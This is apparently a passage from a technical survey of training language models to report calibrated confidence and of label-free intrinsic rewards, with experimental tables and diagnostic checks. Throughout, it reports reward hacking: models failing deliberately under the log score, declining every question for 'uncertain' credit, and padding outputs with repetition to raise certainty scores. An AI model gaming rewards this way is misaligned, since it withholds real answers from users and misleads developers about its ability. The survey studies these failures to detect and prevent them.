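With the log score, a model gets a higher expected reward by failing deliberately than by making an honest attempt whenever its chance of success is below about 65 percent. Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding this: at any confidence p, the penalty for a right answer minus the penalty for a wrong one must not exceed the reward for correctness. For the squared gap, this difference is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1. For the log score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero. Keeping confidence between 0.001 and 0.999 would cap it at 6.9, so a correctness reward of 7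 would suffice.

The researchers tested the prediction with a game in which the model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicts the next one. The prompt also allows an invalid answer with zero confidence. When trained with the log score, the model learned to give the invalid answer almost every time, so its accuracy was 0 and its calibration was perfect. With RLCR, it was right 34.4 percent of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, where the prompt did not suggest an invalid answer, training with the log score did not cause this behavior. Accuracy was 59.5 percent and ECE was 0.07, slightly worse than with RLCR.

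RLCR removes the reason to present a guess as certain, but it does not teach a model to abstain, since a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right still earns 0.01 on average if the model states that confidence. RLCR also rewards progress on hard questions less than progress on easy ones. Raising the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. A right-or-wrong reward adds 0.1 in both cases.

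### Results of RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. To vary the uncertainty, they removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The table shows results on ordinary HotpotQA questions and average results across the six other tasks, which include trivia, science and mathematics.

| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other tasks | AUROC | ECE |
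|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLVR with a second model trained to predict errors | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task. Its accuracy was 0.9 points below RLVR's, well within the margin of error of about 3 points. Answer probability needed no special training and ranked the HotpotQA answers slightly better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.69. A system that only has to pick doubtful answers for review could therefore use answer probability on that task. On the other tasks, RLCR ranked answers better on average.

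RLCR's ECE varied widely around that average. On TriviaQA it was 0.06, compared with 0.38 for RLVR. On SimpleQA, where RLCR got only 12.1 percent of questions right, its ECE was 0.34. On CommonsenseQA, RLCR got 91.3 percent right but had an ECE of 0.30. RLVR's ECE there was 0.09, because it is usually nearly certain of its answers and the questions happened to be easy.

Most of the improvement in calibration comes from the reward. When the researchers told the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip this analysis, ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, but the average output shrank from 249 to 113 tokens, which is a reasonable tradeoff when output length matters.

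On mathematics, RLCR was about as accurate as RLVR (72.7 versus 72.9 percent) and reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The analyses were often generic, so the researchers tried a supervised warm-up in which the model imitated 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on other tasks dropped from 50.9 to 43.8 percent. On those tasks, the model often found the right answer but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against this raised accuracy to 49.8 percent. When a model trained on a single kind of task does worse on others, reading some of its outputs can help show whether it has forgotten how to do them.

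Damani and colleagues also used the trained confidence to weight votes. Averaged over seven datasets, this was more accurate than taking a plain majority vote, choosing the single most confident answer, or weighting votes by the probability of the text. They plot these results as curves, so it is hard to say how large the gain was. Stated confidence can change a vote more easily than the token scores used by DeepConf, because it can vary by a large factor. The gain may still be small, as in the trivia test described earlier, where weighting by a trained confidence added half a point.

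The trained model's confidences were also sometimes inconsistent with each other. When it gave several different answers to the same HotpotQA question over repeated attempts, its confidences in them added up to about 1, as they should. But on unfamiliar tasks the total was often above 1, though closer to 1 than the RLVR model's total.

### Training the confidence after the answer is fixed

The log score is safe if the reward cannot influence the answer. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) have the model answer first, then treat that answer as part of the prompt and train only the tokens that state a confidence from 0 to 10. Training never rewards the choice of answer, so the model gains nothing by answering wrongly on purpose. When Damani and colleagues rewarded calibration alone and applied the reward to the whole output, including the answer, accuracy fell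 to zero.

For numerical stability, Bani-Harouni and colleagues keep confidence at least 0.001 away from 0 and 1. Their printed formula does this only for right answers, so a wrong answer at full confidence would still have an infinite penalty. Anyone who reimplements the method should limit both cases, as their text describes. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, which they trained separately for QAMPARI, a set of questions with several answers each, and tested without further training on the last two sets:

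| Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.586 | 0.859 |
| QAMPARI | 0.532 | 0.082 | 0.605 | 0.695 |
| MedQA, medical exam questions | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.508 | 0.665 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.543 | 0.639 |

Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 63.1 percent, and on four other models it changed by at most 1.7 points, even though confidence training updates weights the model also uses for answering. A probe on the hidden states had a slightly lower ECE on TriviaQA, 0.019, but a lower AUROC, 0.817. The probe transferred poorly to MedQA, where its AUROC was 0.551. Agreement among ten reasoning traces reached an AUROC of 0.821 but took much more compute per question.

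Right-or-wrong outcomes are a noisy training signal. If a model has a 70 percent chance of answering a question correctly, each attempt says either 1 or 0, and never 0.7. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, replace the outcome with a smoother target:

1. Sample several answers to each training question, turn them into embeddings, and compute an entropy that is high when the embeddings are spread out.
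2. Use Platt scaling on separate labelled questions to convert the entropy into a probability that the answer is wrong.
3. Train the model with GRPO to state that probability for an answer it has already written. The reward is 1 − max(0.05, gap), where gap is the distance between the stated and target probabilities.

If the target is 0.40 and the model states 0.30, it earns a reward of 0.90. Any value from 0.35 to 0.45 earns the maximum of 0.95. After training, the model needs no extra samples.

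With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ECE on trivia and search questions was 7.2 percent, against 15.7 percent for a model trained with the Brier score as its reward and 42.0 percent without training. On grade-school mathematics, which was not in the training data, ECE was 3.15 percent, against 33.28 percent with the Brier reward and 32.22 percent without training. The Brier-trained model ranked answers slightly better on the training tasks, with an AUROC of 83.4 against 81.5 percent, and the two trained models were almost equal on mathematics. The comparison used a reward for calibration only, so it did not test RLCR, and the large difference on mathematics comes from one model and one dataset.

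Like disagreement scores, this method fails to detect mistakes the model always repeats. The target for such a mistake would be a low probability of error, so training would reward the model for sounding sure. Platt scaling raises the target only to the average error rate among questions with similarly low entropy.

### Rewarding an admission of uncertainty

Some developers want a model to decline questions it is unsure about instead of stating a confidence percentage. A simple reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed credit, such as 0.5, for answering "uncertain". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate credits reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

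Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, found that a fixed credit for uncertain outputs can also fail badly, which they trace to how GRPO normalises rewards. With eight outputs and a credit of 0.5, an uncertain output on an easy question (six right, one wrong, one uncertain) gets an advantage of −0.90. On a hard question (six wrong, two uncertain), each uncertain output gets +1.73. The +1.73 would be the same with a credit of 0.1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Training therefore strongly pushes a model that mostly fails towards declining every question.

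When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on mathematics with a credit of 0.5 or more for "uncertain" responses, their share rose to 100 percent. The share stayed near zero for Qwen3-8B, which solves most of the same problems. The negative advantage of "uncertain" responses on easy questions, which Zeng and colleagues treat as a bias, results partly from the credit itself, because a credit of 0.5 makes declining worthwhile only when the chance of being right is below 50 percent.

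UCPO normalises the right and wrong outputs among themselves, and gives each uncertain output the advantage of a right one multiplied by

γ = [P_w / (P_u + P_w)]·(1 − P_u) − [P_r / (P_r + P_w)]·P_u

where P_r, P_w and P_u are the shares of right, wrong and uncertain outputs. With three right, three wrong and two uncertain, γ is 0.33, so the update encourages admitting uncertainty. With one right, one wrong and six uncertain, γ is −0.34, and the update discourages it. UCPO skips questions without at least one right and one wrong output, and with only eight outputs per question it also smooths γ over the batch.

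The table shows precision, the share of answered questions that the model got right, and F1, which also counts declined questions against it.

| Model and tasks | Precision, untrained | Precision, UCPO | F1, untrained | F1, ordinary GRPO | F1, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 75.5 | 79.6 | 75.5 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 19.1 | 28.5 | 19.1 | 20.1 | 22.7 |
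| Qwen3-8B, general | 71.9 | 79.7 | 71.9 | 73.0 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general | 43.9 | 58.6 | 43.9 | 49.3 | 43.1 |

UCPO had the best average precision in all four rows, but on general tasks it declined to answer so many questions that F1 did not improve. The Llama model declined 47 percent of those questions. Its precision and F1 imply that it answered about 36 percent of all the general questions correctly, down from 44 percent before training. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the share of right answers fell from 23 to 11 percent. UCPO is a good choice only if a wrong answer is much worse than a missing one.

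### Rewarding self-assessment

A model can also learn to report how consistent its own answers are. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, call a stated confidence faithful if it matches how consistently the model's other samples support the same sentence. In their method, RLMF, the model attaches a confidence to every sentence and then predicts what share of those confidences are faithful. Training rewards faithfulness, along with accuracy, calibration against correct answers and format. If an output is more faithful than average, RLMF multiplies that part of its advantage by 1 + Z, where

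Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

Suppose three of four confidences are faithful, a share of 0.75. A model that predicted a share of 0.95 gets a multiplier of 1.96, and one that predicted 0.25 gets 1.75, so even a poor self-assessment nearly doubles the signal. Part of RLMF's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning may come from this extra weight on faithful outputs rather than from the self-assessment.

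Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions about obscure facts and tested on ten datasets. Their faithfulness score runs from 0 to 1. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.60 before training, 0.77 after ordinary reinforcement learning with the same rewards, and 0.84 after RLMF. For Qwen3-8B, the scores were 0.54, 0.51 and 0.83. Ordinary reinforcement learning worked for Qwen on the training task, where it scored 0.75, but not on most other tasks. With a special prompt and no extra training, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70.

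A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then rewrites the answer, replacing the numbers with phrases such as "probably" that suit the audience. The faithfulness scores after rewriting were 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. Human judges preferred the wording to that of an earlier method in 95 to 98 percent of comparisons, depending on the criterion. A later section covers how readers interpret such phrases.

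A model can be perfectly faithful without being correct, for example if it always gives the same wrong answer and expresses certainty. RLMF's additional rewards only partly counteract this. For Llama, the consistency of the answers predicted correctness less well after RLMF (Brier score 0.26) than after ordinary training (0.20).

Lee and Lee's RL-ARC keeps RLCR's target but asks the model for two confidences, a in its answer and r in its reasoning. It subtracts 0.4(a − r)² from RLCR's reward if the answer is right, and 0.15r² if it is wrong. With a = 0.9 and r = 0.6, the reward is 0.95 for a right answer and −0.86 for a wrong one.

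The extra terms slightly change which stated confidence earns the most reward. If an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right and the model has no further information about whether it is, the expected reward is highest at an answer confidence of about 0.57. RL-ARC therefore rewards slightly understating confidence, which helps a model that tends to be overconfident.

Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics. The table gives accuracy and ECE, first for mathematics and then for six unfamiliar tasks.

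| Model | Reward | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE | Accuracy, new tasks | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLVR | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
| | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |
| Llama-8B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 |
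| | RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
| | RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

In these tests, RLCR lowered the Llama model's accuracy on mathematics by 7.4 points, a much larger drop than in Damani and colleagues' experiments, and RL-ARC recovered more than half of that. The smaller differences are less certain because the mathematics average includes two AIME contests with only 30 problems each. If all six tests count equally, one AIME problem changes the average by about half a point.

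### Signs that the training has failed

ECE can fall simply because a model has become less confident about everything. Lee and Lee tested for this by shuffling RL-ARC's confidences among the questions, which removes any link between a confidence and its answer. On new tasks, Qwen2.5-7B's ECE rose only from 0.16 to 0.19, still far below RLVR's 0.50. More than 90 percent of the improvement over RLVR therefore came from the overall distribution of confidences. The model's confidences also barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54.

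The Brier score makes the problem visible. A constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy A gets a Brier score of A(1 − A), and training should achieve a lower one:

| Reward and model | Test | Brier score after training | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | Six other tasks | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| RLCR, Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 0.28 | 0.24 |
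| RLCR, Qwen3-8B | Six other tasks | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| RL-ARC, Qwen2.5-7B | Six new tasks | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| RL-ARC, Qwen3-8B | Six new tasks | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The constant has an unfair advantage because it uses the accuracy on the test, but two of the six results are worse than the constant's, including one on the task used for training.

Excessive hedging is easier to detect. When training rewards "uncertain" as a response, precision should rise as the model declines more questions, and the share it declines should level off. If that share keeps climbing while the number of right answers drops, the model is earning reward by responding "uncertain" instead of attempting the questions. When Zeng and colleagues removed UCPO's adjustable multiplier, Llama declined about 80 percent of questions.

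The model learns the chance that its answer will pass the answer check, so errors in the check carry over into its confidence. If a check rejects 10 percent of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, the model should learn to state a confidence of 0.81 for an answer with a 90 percent chance of being right. Bani-Harouni and colleagues marked TriviaQA answers by word overlap, which can reject a correct full sentence, so their low ECE partly measures agreement with that rule. Damani and colleagues found that noisy checks could make training on mathematics unstable, and they kept only problems with numerical answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that language models used as graders sometimes accept wrong but plausible bluffs. A reward based on such a grader would teach the model to be confident in its bluffs.

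All of this evidence comes from small models:

| Method | What the training signal is based on | Can the reward change the answers? | Largest model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Whether the answer is right | Yes | 8 billion parameters |
| Rewarding Doubt | Whether the answer is right | No | 9 billion |
| Entropy targets | Disagreement among samples, converted to an error rate | No | 7 billion |
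| UCPO | Right, wrong or declined | Yes | 8 billion |
| RLMF | Mainly consistency with the model's other samples | Yes | 8 billion |
| RL-ARC | Whether the answer is right, and confidence in the reasoning | Yes | 8 billion |

Bani-Harouni and colleagues expect their method to work on larger models but lacked the computing power to test this. Damani and colleagues suspect that larger models would more quickly learn to exploit a reward for calibration alone. A stronger model also makes fewer mistakes on the same questions. If it answers 98 percent of them correctly, 20,000 training questions yield only about 400 errors, so developers would need harder questions to train it to state low confidence when it is likely to be wrong.

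## Using the model's own certainty as the reward

The training program computes an intrinsic reward from the model's own outputs or probabilities. Unlike most of the rewards in the previous section, this reward does not require answers already marked right or wrong, so developers can train on questions whose answers nobody has collected or nobody knows. The drawback is that the reward does not depend on whether an answer is true.

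### Three rewards in the same GRPO step

Self-certainty, negative entropy and agreement with the majority answer can each replace the answer check in GRPO, and the rest of the step stays the same. The table shows the resulting advantages for four invented solutions to a problem whose correct answer is 12.

| Final answer | Self-certainty | Mean token entropy | Advantage from reference answer | From self-certainty | From negative entropy | From majority |
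|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 16 | 0.3 | −0.58 | −1.41 | +1.41 | +0.58 |
| 7 | 17 | 0.5 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.41 | +0.58 |
| 12 | 18 | 0.4 | +1.73 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.73 |
| 7 | 17 | 0.4 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 | +0.58 |

Only self-certainty favours the correct solution here, but different numbers could reverse that. Because GRPO removes the scale of the rewards, self-certainties of 16.99, 17.00, 17.01 and 17.00 would give the same advantages. Self-certainty and entropy also favour some solutions over others even when all four are correct.

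Zhao and colleagues use self-certainty as the only reward in their method, Intuitor. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 competition problems, with seven solutions per problem. These are the accuracies of the 3B model, in percent:

| Reward | Grade-school mathematics | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 |
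| Reference answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 |
| Majority answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 |

Intuitor achieved most of the gain in mathematics without seeing an answer, and it was the only one of the three to improve programming. It computes self-certainty with the model being trained instead of a frozen copy. In their survey, Wang and colleagues credit this choice with preventing reward hacking, where a model raises its reward without getting better at the task, but the longer training runs described below contradict that.

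Agarwal and colleagues (2025) rewarded low entropy, using either the negative of the mean token entropy or the log-probability of the output. They trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than GRPO, and sampled several outputs per prompt. Later researchers used both rewards with GRPO. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) introduced a similar method, RENT, and reported gains on mathematics and science questions across model families and sizes. *Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared RENT with other rewards on eight benchmarks. RENT raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 40.0 to 44.0 percent, while a reward based on reference answers raised it to 47.8 percent.

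The majority reward comes from *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning) by Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025). For each question, the model writes 64 solutions, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Solutions that match the label get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the 64 solutions. Zuo and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model for each benchmark, using that benchmark's test questions without their answers.

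| Model | AIME 2024 before | After | MATH-500 before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% | 40.2% | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 26.9% | 46.7% | 82.3% | 89.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 10.0% | 48.6% | 63.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8% | 0% | 40.8% | 51.0% |

Some of these gains reflect better presentation more than better reasoning. Zhao and colleagues' 1.5B model produced repetitive text before training, and its score on grade-school mathematics rose from 0.2 to 71.1 percent. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* says the Qwen2.5-Math models gained so much because they often failed to follow instructions at first and so started with scores near zero. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards can also help some base models, which have had no instruction training. A convincing test of an intrinsic reward therefore needs a comparison run with random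 rewards.

### How a majority grows

Suppose a model answers a question with A in 60 percent of samples and B in 40 percent. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate what the majority reward does to A's share p. If training fully optimised the reward in each round, the new share would be

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Here β is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the current model. The formula multiplies the odds of A by e^(1/β) in each round. If that factor is 2, A's share rises from 60 percent to 75, 86, 92 and 96 percent over four rounds. Real updates move only part of the way each time, but in the same direction. Accuracy on this question therefore approaches 100 percent if A is right and zero if B is right. In the second case, the model eventually stops producing B, and even training with the reference answer could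 not then easily correct it, because GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model samples.

The net effect depends on how often the majority is right. Suppose 100 questions all have this 60–40 split, and one of the two answers is always correct. If the majority is right on 70 of them, training raises average accuracy from 54 to 70 percent. If the majority is right on only 40, accuracy falls from 48 to 40 percent. With this split, training raises accuracy only if the majority is right on more than half the questions. Training can't lower accuracy on questions that the model never answers correctly.

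Rewarding certainty also works only if, before training starts, the model's more certain solutions to a question are right more often than its less certain ones. In Iwase and colleagues' tests, token confidence did not meet this condition for Ministral3-14B, so rewarding it would favour that model's errors.

He and colleagues prove that the majority reward drives a model's answers to a question towards the initial majority answer, a process they call sharpening, and extend the analysis to other intrinsic rewards. The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes during training. If that were always true, a trained model could never beat a majority vote by the original model. Zuo and colleagues trained a model that did, so some majorities must have changed.

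One reason is that training on one question affects the model's answers to others. He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 problems, one at a time, with average log-probability as the reward. Training changed whether the greedy answer was right for only three problems, and otherwise strengthened the model's initial preference. They then trained the model on six problems where the most highly rewarded solution was usually wrong. Afterwards, it correctly answered two other problems that it had been getting wrong.

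### Gains that reverse

Longer training usually undoes the improvement. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters on the same 7,500 problems that Zhao and colleagues used. They compared self-certainty, token entropy and average log-probability as rewards, with eight solutions per problem. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates of 128 problems each, or about a third of the data, and then declined, eventually below its starting level. Qwen2.5-Math was an exception and kept improving.

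The early gains came mainly from following the required format. Reasoning improved only a little and got worse after the peak. Words such as "but" and "wait" became rarer, because a reward for low entropy discourages these high-entropy words whether or not the reasoning needs correcting. Models that already followed instructions gained little or got worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to these models' lower initial entropy, which leaves less room to reduce it.

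He and colleagues ran a larger comparison, training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems. At first the majority reward matched or exceeded training with reference answers. Then agreement kept rising while accuracy fell. Tuning the temperature, batch size, number of solutions and penalty changed when the collapse came, but with the most stable settings it still came after about 1,000 updates. The symptoms depended on the reward:

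| Reward | What happened in long training |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty or majority answer | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Product of the token probabilities | Outputs became too short |
| Negative token entropy or average log-probability | Outputs filled up with repeated text |

The last two failures follow from the formulas. A product of probabilities favours short outputs. An average does not penalise length, and a model can raise it by adding phrases that are easy to predict.

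Collapse also depended on the number of training problems. He and colleagues trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 updates each. Training remained stable on sets of up to 128 problems, while sets of 512 or more led to reward hacking. In one test, almost all the initial majority answers to the 32 training problems were wrong. The model converged on those wrong answers, yet its accuracy on two sets of competition problems improved.

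These results make test-time training on a small set look fairly safe, but the large gain on MATH-500 does not show that longer training would be stable. Zuo and colleagues made only ten passes over its 500 problems, for a total of 5,000 problem visits. He and colleagues saw collapse on a set of about that size, but each of their runs made 19,200 visits.

The time until collapse may also help developers choose a base model. He et al. trained seven models with the majority reward and recorded when each collapsed, defined as fewer than 1 percent of the rewards agreeing with those from reference answers. Models that lasted longer gained more from ordinary RLVR, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. But the seven collapse times fall into two clusters, 14 to 22 updates and 112 to 195, so the correlation may reflect little more than a difference between these two groups.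 The paper calls the test label-free, although its definition of collapse requires reference answers.

### How correct answers disappear

Average accuracy can rise while the model gets worse at many individual problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked each problem through training with the majority reward. Across three models and two benchmarks, the models could already reliably solve 44.5 percent of the problems. They learned to solve another 0.7 percent, and their accuracy dropped on 21.6 percent.

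The damage was concentrated in the weakest model. On MATH-500, 53.8 percent of problems got worse for Llama-3.2-3B, 13.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8 percent for Qwen3-4B. Lin and colleagues describe these problems as corrupted from correct to incorrect, which is too strong. Llama's average accuracy rose from 43.9 to 52.1 percent. If the figures describe the same run, the problems that did not get worse could account for at most 46.2 of those 52.1 points, so the model must still have solved some of the problems that got worse some of the time.

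On the problems that Llama ended up getting worse at or always getting wrong, the correct answer received about 58 percent of votes at the start of training and almost none by the last third. Lin and colleagues call the period before this loss the extinction window. They detect it with the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one update to the next. The flip rate rose early and then dropped, and accuracy fell only afterwards. A low flip rate can also mean that the model has settled on right answers, so the flip rate alone cannot identify errors.

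Sampling noise matters most during this period. If the model gives one answer 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent, the less common answer will get a majority of eight samples 17 percent of the time, and training will then reinforce that answer.

This account treats each problem separately, so it does not explain why collapse requires many problems. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes this requirement to the parameters the problems share. Some parameter changes move all answers in the same direction, for example towards the same number. With N problems, the parameters specific to one problem receive 1/N of the training signal, while the shared ones receive a contribution from every problem. With a larger N, the model therefore takes longer to settle on an answer to each problem, and a small shared bias has more time to grow. Eventually the model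 may give the same answer to every problem.

In Ding's mathematical model, with two possible answers and three samples per problem, collapse starts at roughly this number of problems:

N_c ≈ 2.6 / (λ² · ln(F*/F)), where F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Here λ is the strength of the shared influence, p is the initial majority share, F is the speed at which one problem sharpens, and F* ≈ 0.096 is its maximum. With λ = 0.1, the threshold is about 370 problems when p is 0.60 and about 10,000 when p is 0.75. Above p = 0.79, the mathematical model never collapses. This could reconcile Zhang and colleagues' finding that base models have more to gain from sharpening with He and colleagues' finding that they collapse sooner. In Ding's account, base models collapse sooner because more of their problems are undecided.

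Ding tested the explanation on a small Transformer that compared sums of digits. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. Predicting collapse from the untrained network was no more accurate than always predicting collapse. Ding did not test pretrained language models, so the threshold of 370 is an illustration, not a safe limit for such models.

### Do the proposed repairs remove the cause?

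Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, begin with a stark example. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor, its mean self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 between updates 30 and 80, while its accuracy fell from 73.43 percent to zero. They argue that a high average can hide uncertain tokens. Their method, SIF, requires a solution to look certain throughout:

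1. Leave out solutions below a minimum length. Sort the self-certainty values of each remaining solution's tokens from high to low.
2. Average the values in ten windows, which run from the most certain tokens to the least certain.
3. Count one solution as beating another if it has the higher average in at least eight windows.
4. Give a reward of 1 to solutions that beat at least three quarters of the others, and 0 to the rest. Skip the problem if all rewards are equal.

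The table compares SIF at the end of training with Intuitor at its best checkpoint, which Lu and colleagues chose by validation accuracy. The figures are averages over 12 benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Intuitor, best | SIF, final | Majority reward, best | Reference answers, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 24.9% | 26.2% | 27.1% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 39.2% | 35.6% | 36.1% |
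| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 45.3% | 43.7% | 43.8% |

SIF beat training with reference answers on both Qwen models. A certainty score is unlikely to be more informative about correctness than the correct answer itself, so other settings, such as the minimum length, may explain part of SIF's lead. Between the middle and end of a run, accuracy on the training batch fell from 75.2 to 71.1 percent with SIF and from 68.6 to 24.6 percent with Intuitor. A wrong solution can still earn a high reward under SIF if the model is certain of it throughout. SIF therefore delays collapse, but the experiments are too short to show for how long.

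Du and colleagues' Dual Consensus changes how the model chooses the majority label. The model first writes 16 solutions as usual. A temporary copy then takes one training step that makes its most likely tokens less likely, and writes 16 more. The label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean, 2p₀p₁/(p₀ + p₁), where p₀ and p₁ are its shares of the first and second sets. Suppose A has 60 percent of the first set and 20 percent of the second, while B has 40 and 50 percent. A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.44, so B becomes the label. Solutions that answer B get a reward of 1, and those that answer A, the original majority, get 0.5. Among the first 16 solutions, the advantages are about +1.2 for B and −0.8 for A, so training now favours B.

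If B is right, this corrects an error that an ordinary vote would have reinforced. But if A also leads the second set, training strengthens A as before. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when both sets share a bias. Qwen3-8B-Base trained with their method averaged 50.9 percent over eight benchmarks, compared with 50.2 percent with the ordinary majority reward and 53.5 percent with rewards based on reference answers. They trained for two passes over about 14,000 problems, or roughly 220 updates. He and colleagues' most stable runs lasted 1,000 updates, so a run this short gives little evidence about eventual collapse.

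Lin and colleagues' own fix, TTRL-Guard, reduces the reward while votes are unstable, gives a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes, and often skips problems whose contested votes have settled. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over four benchmarks from 42.3 to 45.5 percent. Much of the improvement came from AIME 2025, where the 8.5-point gain amounts to less than three problems. TTRL-Guard delays the loss of alternative answers but does not identify which is correct. Ding tried a more direct remedy, adding a bonus for varied answers across problems. This stopped the small Transformer from giving every problem the same answer, but accuracy still fell to chance.

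Removing the cause requires evidence from outside the model's own preferences. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it relies less on independent evidence. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to check the answers, so that a popular wrong answer can lose the vote. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one, as with computer programs, formal proofs and arithmetic puzzles.

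He and colleagues tested a weaker version on puzzles where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. The model checked its own solutions, and its verdict was the reward. This worked much better than rewarding log-probability. The reward became less accurate around update 200, as the model started to exploit its own checks, but then recovered. One of the two verification prompts did not work with the base model. Running the arithmetic in a program would avoid relying on the model to check itself.

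### Checks before and during training

Intrinsic rewards need no labels, but testing them does. A few hundred labelled questions from the intended task are enough for these checks:

1. Sample 16 answers to each question and compare the accuracy of the majority answer with the average accuracy of single answers. The majority's accuracy is a rough forecast of what sharpening can achieve. If it is no higher, a majority reward has little to offer.
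2. For a certainty reward, compute AUROC within questions. A value near or below 0.5 is a reason not to train.
3. Run a short training session with random rewards, and count only the improvement beyond it.
4. Test held-out accuracy every ten updates or so, since the peak can come within 20, and keep the best checkpoint.

During training, these are the signs of trouble:

| Sign | How to measure it | Likely problem |
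|---|---|---|
| Entropy falls much faster than with reference answers | Mean token entropy in both runs | The model is losing alternatives before it has found the right answers |
| Certainty or agreement rises but held-out accuracy does not | Both curves on one plot | The reward no longer tracks correctness |
| Different problems get the same answer | Share of the most common answer across problems | A shared bias is spreading |
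| Majority answers suddenly stop changing | Flip rate | Wrong answers may have taken over contested problems |
| Outputs shrink or repeat themselves | Length, and share of the most frequent word | The model is exploiting the reward formula |

Held-out accuracy should determine when to stop training. The other measurements can look alarming even when a run is going well, because successful sharpening also lowers entropy and makes votes more stable.

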